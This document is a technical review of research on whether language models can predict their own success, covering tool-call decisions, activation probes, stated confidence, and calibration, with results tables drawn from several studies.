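
The researchers scored these decisions by keeping only the first K calls, where K is the number the budget allowed, and comparing their gain with that of the K best calls. All the models fell short, partly because they couldn't see later questions. Even a model that knew its own abilities perfectly couldn't know, while answering the tenth question, whether the four-hundredth would benefit more from a search.

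### Estimating need and utility

Wu and colleagues then trained small neural networks to decide whether to call the tool, using the open models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a question. One network, the "latent need estimator", predicts whether the model will fall short without the tool. Another, the "latent utility estimator", predicts whether a call will raise the score. They tested both on questions not used in training.

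Need was usually easier to predict than utility. On the topics, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.78 for need and 0.69 for utility, and for Gemma 0.62 and 0.57. Need depends only on the question and the model, while utility also depends on what results the search engine returns and how the model uses them. The activations at that point don't yet reflect any search results. Adding a description of the tool to the prompt did not reliably help.

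The need estimator helped models that searched on almost every topic more than it helped one that was already selective. With searches limited to 40% of topics, Gemma scored 0.71 when the estimator chose the topics and 0.67 with the model's own first searches. Choosing topics at random would have scored 0.68, so most of the estimator's advantage is an improvement over chance. GPT-OSS-120B, the selective model, scored 0.72 either way but used fewer searches when it made its own decisions.

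An accurate estimate of need can still lead to bad decisions. Llama 3.2 3B failed 82% of the word problems without a calculator, and the need estimator sent 86% of them to the calculator. The model's accuracy was then 10%, which was better than the 2% it got when it decided for itself but well below the 18% it got without a calculator.

### Need measured by repeated attempts

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had each model try every problem ten times without a tool. They counted a problem as needing a tool for a given model if that model failed at least once, so the same problem can need a tool for one model but not for another.

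This standard is strict, since a model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. Using 15 attempts makes it stricter and raises the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool from 32% to 35%.

They tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator available, and on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a search tool. A mismatch is either a call that the model didn't need or a missing call that it did need. The call rates below come from the published counts:

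| Task | Model | Needed a tool | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 42% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 27% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 32% | 18% | 31% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 31% | 40% | 34% | 42% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 43% | 21% | 31% |
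| | Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 26% | 17% | 33% |

In seven of the eight cases, models called a tool more often when they needed one. But never calling a tool would have given a lower mismatch rate in seven of the eight cases, because the only mismatches would have been the problems that needed one. This comparison counts unneeded and missing calls as equally bad, although an unneeded call to a free and reliable calculator does little harm and a missing call may lead to a wrong answer.

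Larger models weren't always better at matching tool calls to the problems that needed them. Qwen3-8B had a much higher mismatch rate than Qwen3-4B on arithmetic but a lower one on TruthfulQA.

### When the model says whether it needs a tool

In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues first asked each model whether it was necessary to use a tool, allowing only "yes" or "no", and then told it to answer the question. They compared the answers with actual need using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for complete disagreement. The same coefficient for the models' ordinary calls, made without the yes-or-no question, follows from the published counts:

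| Task | Model | Ordinary calls and need | Stated judgment and need | Judgment and later call disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 4% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 5% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.07 | 0.23 | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 13% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.19 | 36% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | undefined | 0% |
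| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 | −0.04 | 10% |

The models' stated judgments were poor predictors of whether they needed a tool, and neither these judgments nor their ordinary tool calls were consistently the better predictor. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question, so its coefficient is undefined.

The models usually acted in line with the judgment they had just stated, but this doesn't show that the same judgment guides them when they aren't asked for it. Asking first changed whether the model called a tool on 18–49% of the arithmetic problems and 21–35% of the TruthfulQA questions. Once a model has written "no", that word is part of the text it continues from, so a tool call becomes less likely.

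### The "knowing-doing gap"

Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on the models' internal activations to look for judgments the models don't state. One predicts whether the model needs a tool, and the other whether it will call one. In most cases where Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B called a tool they didn't need or didn't call one they needed, the first probe was right about the need. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap, in which the model recognizes that it needs a tool but fails to act on it.

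The activations do contain useful information about need. When the researchers forced the models to follow the first probe on problems it hadn't seen, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on arithmetic fell from 42% to 9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's on TruthfulQA fell from 29% to 16%. Both are well below the rates for a model that never calls a tool. But the researchers report only the mismatch rate, and the calculator results for Llama 3.2 3B show that calls that match need can still lower accuracy.

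It is less clear whether the probe detects a model's estimate of its own chances of success. The arithmetic problems range from sums such as 21 + 59 to products of two three-digit numbers, so a probe could do well by recognizing the type of problem, which a model must represent to solve it even if it makes no such estimate. The probe was also less accurate on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives fewer clues to difficulty.

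Cheng and colleagues also found that the two probes use nearly unrelated directions in the activations just before the model starts its answer, including in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. This fits their interpretation, but it would also be expected if need and calls were only weakly related, as the table shows they are. They tested whether the direction that predicts calls has a causal role by pushing the activations along it, which reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions. They had no such test for the direction that predicts need, because no visible output shows a model's internal estimate of need, and they describe that evidence as correlational.

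### Does a call express a belief?

In all these comparisons, a call may reflect habit, training or instructions rather than an expectation of success. A model trained on many examples of calculator use may call a calculator whenever a problem contains a multiplication sign. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like this, calling the calculator on nearly every problem even though the calls made its results worse or left them at zero.

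The prompt's instructions also make tool calls harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues treat a call as a sign that the model expects the tool to be useful, but their prompt tells Gemma to use tools only when it genuinely needs external information, and to answer directly if it already knows the answer. A model that follows these instructions will search when it doesn't know an answer, even if it expects the search to fail.

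The researchers also asked each model whether it needed help, using a separate prompt that did not describe the tool. GPT-OSS-120B's answers mostly matched its later tool calls, while GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after reporting that it needed no help. So tool calls and stated needs are not interchangeable, at least in some models, and the results don't show which is closer to a belief. The stated needs also changed when the researchers rephrased the question, for example from "Do you need help?" to "Do you know the answer?"

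In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that larger models sometimes answered in words on tasks where a smaller model wrote code and did better. Here too, the cause is ambiguous, since the larger models may have overestimated their reasoning in words, or they may have had a stronger habit of explaining things in words, without estimating their chance of success.

Even a deliberate tool call gives little information about how confident the model is. Calling a tool makes sense whenever the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. If there is no penalty for using a calculator, a gain of one percentage point is enough. GPT-5.5 got 99% of the products of smaller numbers right without a calculator. When it had one, it used it on 66% of them and got all of them right. Most of these calls were unnecessary, but they would have been sensible even for a model that correctly estimated its accuracy without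 the calculator at 99%.

In principle, such decisions could measure a model's confidence if the options had prices. If a right answer is worth $1 and a model stops calling a tool once a call costs more than 20 cents, it is acting as if the call raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points. This applies the logic of the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered to the difference between two strategies. The method works only if the model responds sensibly to prices. In the budget experiment by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 barely changed how often they searched as the price rose, so their searches are almost no guide to the gain they expected.

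## Do internal activations predict success better than a model's words?

A model's written forecast reflects little of the information in its internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts success from those activations. Probes are often quite good at separating the problems a model will solve from those it will fail, and in one direct comparison they led to better decisions than the model's stated confidence. But a probe learns from a record of the model's past successes and failures, and another model's activations often predict those results just as well.

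### Training a probe

Training takes four steps:

1. The model reads a problem, and the researcher saves the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Activations at this point can reflect the whole problem.
2. The model attempts the problem with a fixed strategy, and the researcher labels the problem 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
3. After hundreds or thousands of problems, the researcher fits a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the activations.
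4. The researcher tests the classifier on problems it has not seen.

The classifier usually has the same logistic form as the one Stein and colleagues used to combine ten ratings, but its inputs are activations. These inputs can far outnumber the training problems. One probe for the model Qwen3-4B has 94,720 inputs and 900 training problems, so it could fit the training labels perfectly by coincidence. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and evaluate the probe only on unseen problems.

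Activations also represent the problem's text, so a probe should be compared with predictors that use only the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues used two such predictors, one based on the problem's length and one on how often each word appears in it. They trained probes for several small Qwen models, a small DeepSeek model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The problems came from four math sources and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In most of the math tests, a model succeeded if the most common of its five sampled answers was right.

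On MATH, a competition problem set with 5,000 test questions, the probes for GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen math models scored an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. Word frequencies alone scored 0.76 to 0.78, so the activations added useful information, but the wording already provided much of the predictive power. On LiveCodeBench, the probes for the three smaller models scored 0.81 to 0.91, while word frequencies scored 0.83 to 0.86.

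### Human difficulty and the model's own success

A probe might only detect which problems people find hard. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), for which students' results show how hard each problem is for people. They trained one set of probes to predict this human difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate. They scored both sets by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

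The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Noise explains part of this gap. GPT-OSS-20B's success rates came from five attempts per problem, so they could take only six values, and many problems tied at 100%. But the Qwen models' correlations reached only 0.64 even with 50 attempts per problem.

The probes picked up more than how hard a problem is for humans. At every reasoning setting, they predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. As reasoning effort rose, the correlation between the probes' predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

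GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer chains of thought on problems that students found harder, even when it could solve them reliably. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that length tracks human difficulty and not the model's own chance of failure. But longer answers were also correct less often, so their data don't fully separate the two.

### Does longer reasoning make success harder to foresee?

The best-known result from this work is that the average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. However, the accuracy figures are for MATH alone, and the AUROC is an average over three test sets. The separate results look quite different (accuracy in brackets):

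| Test set | Problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 (87%) | 0.84 (91%) | 0.86 (92%) |
| GSM8K, school math | 1,319 | 0.77 (90%) | 0.66 (93%) | 0.68 (94%) |
| AIME 2025, a hard competition | 30 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.60 (83%) | 0.38 (93%) |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.79 (60%) | 0.74 (78%) | 0.69 (84%) |

On MATH, the AUROC did not fall. About four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where the model at its high setting failed only two of 30 problems. The AUROC there depends on how the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The same two failures explain the reported finding that a small neural network recovers much of what the linear probe loses at the high setting. On MATH and GSM8K, the neural network did worse than the linear probe.

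The AMC results are better evidence that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller fall for the same model on MATH problems translated into nine languages, from 0.72 at the low setting to 0.69 at the high one.

One likely reason is that activations at the end of the prompt can't reflect what happens during the answer. A model that reasons at length may find a better method or catch a mistake thousands of words in.

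Another is that longer reasoning changes which problems the model fails. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A forecaster who knows each problem's success rate has an AUROC of 0.88. If longer reasoning raises the 20% rate to 70%, the same forecaster's AUROC falls to 0.72 because the two groups' success rates are now closer together.

A more accurate model also gives the probe fewer failures to learn from. The AMC probes had only 640 training problems, and the model at its high setting would have failed about 100 of them. The MATH probes had 6,000 training problems and several hundred failures, which may be why they kept predicting well.

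A probe can also read activations after the model has started to answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, using answers that had not stated a conclusion in their first 48 tokens. The AUROC was 0.758, but only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise.

### Probes for tool use

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool. Their benchmark, When2Tool, covers three kinds of need:

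| Kind of need | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation too large | 235 × 48 | The determinant of a 5 × 5 matrix |
| Missing knowledge | The capital of France | The year of an invented event |
| Too many steps to follow | The output of print(2+3) | The output of a program with 20 loops |

Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. A task counts as needing a tool if the model fails it without one. This label doesn't show whether a tool would have helped, and neither do the need estimators of Wu and colleagues.

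The probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 on 2,250 unseen tasks. The models themselves were much less selective, making roughly one to two tool calls per task by default. Telling Qwen3-14B that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut its calls by 54%, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 77%.

Asking the models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool had mixed results. Qwen3-14B made about a quarter fewer calls and lost less than two points of accuracy. Accuracy fell from 80% to 31% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83% to 48% for Llama 3.3 70B, because these models described calling a tool but almost never produced a valid call. Since they failed to carry out their decisions, the drops are little evidence of how well they judged whether they needed a tool.

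Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's answer, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. The model wrote the rest. On average over the six models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

The average combines very different results across models. The four Qwen models made 21–52% fewer calls, and their changes in accuracy ranged from +0.1 to −4.0 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points. Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2 points, but the probe probably contributed little to that gain. Raising the probe's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should have eliminated most calls, but this model's total fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, so its behavior depended little on which of the two sentences it received.

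### Activations against words

In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues chose the opening sentence using either the probe or the model's own judgment, which they measured in two ways. One method asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools and used the probability it gave to "No". At about 0.76 calls per task, this method gave 87.1% accuracy and the probe gave 90.4%. The other method used the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100. It gave 82.4% accuracy with 0.52 calls per task, while the probe gave 84.8% with 0.46.

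The probe was therefore about two to three points better in one model, but it had the advantage of training on 900 labeled outcomes. A fairer comparison would use the same outcomes to fit a classifier to the model's stated ratings, just as Stein and colleagues fitted one to their ten ratings.

When2Tool's designed difficulty levels probably make prediction easier too. The probe for Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.95 on When2Tool, but probes for the same model had only 0.64 to 0.84 on six sets of ordinary search questions, even though each was trained on questions from the set it was tested on.

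### Are probes calibrated?

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks problems, so it can be high even if the probe's 70% forecasts don't come true 70% of the time. Lugoloobi and colleagues adjusted their probes' probabilities on separate data but report only measures of ranking. Sun and colleagues halved the log-odds from their probes, which pulls every forecast toward 50%, because this let them control the number of calls over a good range. Their thresholds therefore can't be read as probabilities of success.

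Paganelli and colleagues measured calibration. They translated 3,000 MATH problems from English into nine other languages and ran eight configurations of open models five times on each version. Translation keeps the mathematics the same but greatly changes the success rate. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the test problems in English and 15% in Swahili.

They trained probes on 2,100 problems in English, on 2,100 spread evenly over the ten languages, or on 2,100 in the language of the test. These are the average results on the nine languages other than English:

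| Training problems | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.697 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| Ten languages | 0.724 | 0.154 | 0.038 |
| Language of the test | 0.746 | 0.149 | 0.032 |

The probes trained in English kept most of their ability to rank problems, but their calibration error was about three times that of probes trained in the test language. The same forecast corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Training on problems from all ten languages reduced the error to nearly the level of probes trained in the test language. A probe can therefore lose its calibration when the problems differ from those it was trained on, even if it still ranks them fairly well.

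This matters when forecasts are used to choose between options. Paganelli and colleagues used probes to choose which of the eight configurations should answer each problem. With probes trained in English and no weight on cost, the chosen models succeeded 80.8% of the time. Recalibrating each model's forecasts raised this to 85.0%. Recalibration doesn't change how each model's forecasts rank the problems, so the whole gain came from making forecasts more comparable across models. Choosing between code and step-by-step reasoning also requires comparable forecasts.

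Probes trained on all ten languages did better still, at 86.6%, only slightly above the 85.9% from always using the strongest configuration. Their main benefit was a 13% lower cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues report a larger saving on MATH, where choosing among models and reasoning settings matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at about 70% lower cost. Most of that saving didn't require a probe, since the medium setting alone reached 91.4% at a similar cost.

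### Does the model "know"?

A probe's success shows only that a trained classifier can predict the outcome from the model's activations. The classifier may be relying only on the type of problem, as with Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Probe results therefore don't establish the claim in the title of Sun and colleagues' paper, that models already know when to call tools, or the similar conclusion that Cheng and colleagues drew from their knowing-doing gap.

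Sun and colleagues tested this partly by training another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, with no information about which tasks Qwen3-4B had failed. At about 0.46 calls per task, this probe gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original, so training on the model's own results did help. But recognizing hard tasks worked about as well as asking the model whether it could solve each task. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out surface signs of difficulty as an explanation.

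The original probe also had an AUROC of at least 0.83 within each difficulty level. But each level mixes 15 types of task, and recognizing the type may be enough to score this well.

A probe that detects a general signal of likely failure should also work on math problems from datasets it wasn't trained on. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH, close to the 0.85 of a probe trained on MATH itself. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.86, so the GSM8K probe had mostly learned something specific to its training problems. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about predicting false answers. After controlling for clues in the question, it found that the model's own awareness contributed much less than earlier work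 had reported.

### Can another model predict it just as well?

If a model has special access to its own chance of success, its activations should predict its results better than another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. For each model, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on different models' activations for the same questions.

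Over all the questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over another model's in predicting its success. This may be because the two models had the same outcome on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed also predicts well whether Llama will. The researchers therefore repeated the test on only the questions that exactly one model answered correctly.

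On these questions, a model's own activations had a small advantage for facts but not for math. When the alternatives also included a larger model, the three models' own activations gave an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative on factual questions. The advantage grew in later layers, which fits the idea that each model recalls a different set of facts. Whether a model can solve a math problem may depend more on the problem itself, which any capable model can represent.

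Other experiments also found little advantage for self-prediction. When Paganelli and colleagues trained probes on all ten languages, Qwen3-4B's activations predicted the success of four of the seven other configurations better than those configurations' own activations did. For the other three, their own activations were better by only about 0.01. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) used an open Qwen model to predict the success of commercial models whose activations are not public, with an AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.84 for GPT-5. The questions came from ten benchmarks, so some of this performance may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

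Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained whole language models, instead of probes, to predict success from the question. Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, which limits what the comparison shows.

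However, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behavior more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that the model has some knowledge of how it behaves, which is different from knowing whether it will succeed.

The most discouraging results for choosing between strategies are the AUROCs behind the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found. On the factual questions where two models' results differed, the published gaps imply that a model's own activations had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, at or barely above chance. These questions resemble discordant instances, which one strategy solves and another fails, except that the differing results come from two models. A probe that ranks problems well across a whole benchmark may do so mostly by recognizing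 those that every option solves or every option fails, where the choice makes no difference.

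## Is miscalibration worst at the ends of the scale, and why?

Stein and colleagues found that their switch's scores were notably miscalibrated at the extremes. Other research shows that forecasts near 100% are often much too high. But miscalibration isn't always worst there, and researchers know very little about forecasts near 0% because models rarely make them.

### Forecasts near 100%

Gemini 3 Pro made one of the largest errors. Before attempting software tasks, it put its chance of success at 99% on average. Kaddour and colleagues found that when it predicted close to 100%, it succeeded only about 20% of the time. Its overall success rate was 22%, so a forecast near 100% gave almost no information about whether it would solve a particular task.

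Across all three models and all the ways of asking, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%. These shares don't directly show how often forecasts at a given level came true, which is what calibration measures, but they do set a limit. The three models succeeded about 28% of the time on average, so even if the other 89% of forecasts for successful attempts were all 70% or higher, only about 36% of the forecasts in that range would have come true.

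The gaps are smaller when models state their confidence after answering. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school math and common misconceptions, and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those questions. Each model's accuracy at its most common number was 10 to 29 percentage points below that number.

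Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 78% of all the questions, so its answers of 100 were hardly more reliable than the rest. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.79 for this model, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. With so many ties at 100 and so little difference in accuracy between 100 and lower answers, the AUROC could be at most about 0.6. The reported ECE of 0.15 is consistent with the figures, since a 21-point gap on 68% of the questions contributes 0.14 by itself.

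Miscalibration is not worst at the top of the scale for every model. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on five sets of questions, and the models mostly stated confidence between 85% and 100%. On the three hardest sets, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini gave a large majority of their answers confidence in that range, and their accuracy was far lower than their confidence. DeepSeek R1 had large gaps between confidence and accuracy when its stated confidence was between 70% and 80%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was overconfident mainly when its stated confidence was between about 60% and 80%.

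Longer reasoning moved more answers toward the top of the confidence scale. Mei and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning setting. On these questions, the ECE rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude between the low and high settings. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so both models had become more confident in answers that were still wrong.

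### One hundred open conjectures

The most detailed evidence on high forecasts made before an attempt comes from the test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open mathematical conjectures, because Khaitan and colleagues published every forecast. In August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures, half obscure and half moderately well known, in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. It could include only conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and it gave each one a probability between 50% and 99%.

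Over the next three weeks, it tried to prove or disprove them, using literature searches, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers then had its solutions checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Some of the formal proofs assume a few geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't yet cover them.

The main analysis leaves out 13 of the 100 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions. The model answered the other two only by exploiting a condition missing from the written question. These are the results for the remaining 87, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures:

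| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved | Success rate | Gap | Odds too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 48 points | 22 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 57 points | 29 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 55 points | 12 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45 points | 8 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% | 90 points | – |

The 90-point gap in the top band comes from a single conjecture, which the model reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would also fail one time in ten at 90%, so this result is almost no evidence about calibration at the top of the scale. The model also gave three forecasts of 99%, but those conjectures were already solved and marked as solved in its own list.

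In the other four bands, the gap in percentage points is roughly the same, though both the gap and the error in the odds are smallest in the highest band. The model was therefore extremely overconfident, but there is no sign that its overconfidence got worse as its forecasts rose.

Nine successes are too few to establish the shape of the curve. They are also not independent, because one argument resolved two of the conjectures and another resolved three. When the researchers grouped related conjectures, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, so even the model's apparent ability to rank the conjectures could be due to chance. The researchers don't report how much effort the model put into each conjecture. If it put more effort into those it gave higher forecasts, that would also make those forecasts look better.

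### Forecasts near 0%

By design, the conjecture test has no forecasts below 50%. Barkan and colleagues report average forecasts and AUROC but no reliability diagram, so their results don't show how well calibrated the models are at either end of the scale. In Dai and Wang's experiment, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. That left few low answers to check.

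The pooled figures from Kaddour and colleagues imply that at least about 10% of the forecasts below 30% came true, but the actual share could be much higher.

The clearest sign of forecasts that are too low comes from Claude Opus 4.5. After it had read the first three quarters of an attempt, its forecasts averaged 17%, but 27% of the attempts succeeded. The ECE was 0.21, about twice the difference between those percentages, so the forecasts must have been too low in some bins and too high in others. Chance probably accounts for part of this, since there were only 100 attempts.

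The AUROC at that point was 0.52, so the forecasts hardly separated successes from failures. If 27% of attempts succeed whatever the forecast, a forecast of 0% is 27 points too low and a forecast of 100% is 73 points too high. Uninformative forecasts are therefore always worst at the ends, especially the end further from the actual success rate.

A score near 0% means something different for the switch that chooses between code and step-by-step reasoning, where it is a confident prediction that reasoning in words will succeed and code will fail. Among the instances where only one strategy succeeded for Gemini-2.0-Flash, each strategy won about half, so uninformative scores would be wrong by about 50 percentage points at both ends.

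### A habit of giving high, round numbers

Rounding alone can't account for gaps of 10 to 29 points, let alone 80. Rounding a forecast to the nearest 5% moves it by at most 2.5 points, and to the nearest 10% by at most 5.

Defaulting to one number could have a much larger effect. If a model writes "100" unless something about the problem looks unusual, most problems will get 100, and the success rate on those problems will be close to the model's overall success rate. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit this pattern.

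Dai and Wang tested for such habits by changing the scale. On the ordinary scale, multiples of five are 21% of the available numbers but made up 89% to 97% of the models' answers. On a scale from 3 to 38, they are 19% of the numbers but still made up 58% to 68% of answers. Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside that scale 21% of the time.

On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers bunched near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 12 points on the ordinary scale. A proportional spread on the new scale would be about five points, but the answers covered only about three. The answers seem to depend partly on which numbers the models tend to write, and not only on an estimate that they can convert to any scale.

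A default number should also stay high when the questions get harder. Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −1 between accuracy and ECE across their datasets for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which would happen if the model's average confidence stayed the same while its accuracy changed. The correlation was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four models.

Other evidence also suggests that models' confidence is biased upward. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a separate confidence for each of four possible answers. Only one answer could be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. On average they added up to more, whichever way the researchers measured confidence. If the errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, they would tend to cancel out in the total.

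### Exaggerated log-odds

A model's predictions might correctly separate easy problems from hard ones but exaggerate the difference. Suppose the stated log-odds are always twice the true log-odds. A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, so the true probability is 75%.

| Stated probability | True probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
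| 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 99% | 91% | 8 points |
| 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

The same happens in reverse below 50%, so a stated 10% would mean 25%. The gap in percentage points is largest near 90% and 10% and shrinks toward the ends of the scale, but the gap in log-odds keeps growing.

Exaggeration alone can't explain the most overconfident results. If a model only stretches its log-odds away from zero, events it forecasts at above 50% should still happen more than half the time. But Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts near 100% came true about 20% of the time, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra resolved fewer than half the conjectures in every band. These models would have to be shifting their forecasts upward, whether or not they also stretch them.

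The conjecture forecasts may even have been compressed rather than stretched. Between the 50–59% and 80–89% bands, the log-odds of the forecasts rose by 1.5, while the log-odds of the actual success rates rose by 2.5. But there were only nine successes, so this difference may be due to chance.

### Random error

Random error makes extreme forecasts too extreme even if the judgments behind them are perfect. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of problems with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. It judges each rate correctly, but the number it writes is equally likely to be 20 points too low, exactly right or 20 points too high. Every 90% forecast then comes from a problem with a 70% success rate, and every 10% forecast from a problem with a 30% success rate, so both are off by 20 points. The 50% forecasts come equally from all three groups and are correct on average.

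| Forecast | True success rates of these problems | Average success rate | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 20 points too low |
| 30% | 30% or 50% | 40% | 10 points too low |
| 50% | 30%, 50% or 70% | 50% | None |
| 70% | 50% or 70% | 60% | 10 points too high |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | 20 points too high |

A problem with a 70% success rate gets a forecast of 90% only when the forecast is too high by chance. Selecting the highest forecasts therefore selects for upward errors, and selecting the lowest selects for downward ones.

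This effect helped resolve an apparent contradiction in research on human judgment. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) reanalyzed three studies and found that the same data could support opposite conclusions. People looked overconfident when the analysis measured how often they were right at each stated probability, but underconfident when it measured what they had stated at each true probability. A model that adds random error to true judgments produced both results.

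In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) distinguish this pattern from a calibration curve that is below the diagonal everywhere, which they regard as a bias toward judging statements true and which may have a different cause. Language models' advance forecasts mostly show the second pattern. The published curves for all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are well below the diagonal.

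Random errors that average zero can't raise the average forecast, so they can't explain why models overestimate their success rates overall. Averaging repeated forecasts for the same problem cancels much of the error that varies from one forecast to the next. *Blind Spots* averaged five forecasts per task and still found overestimates of 13 to 41 points.

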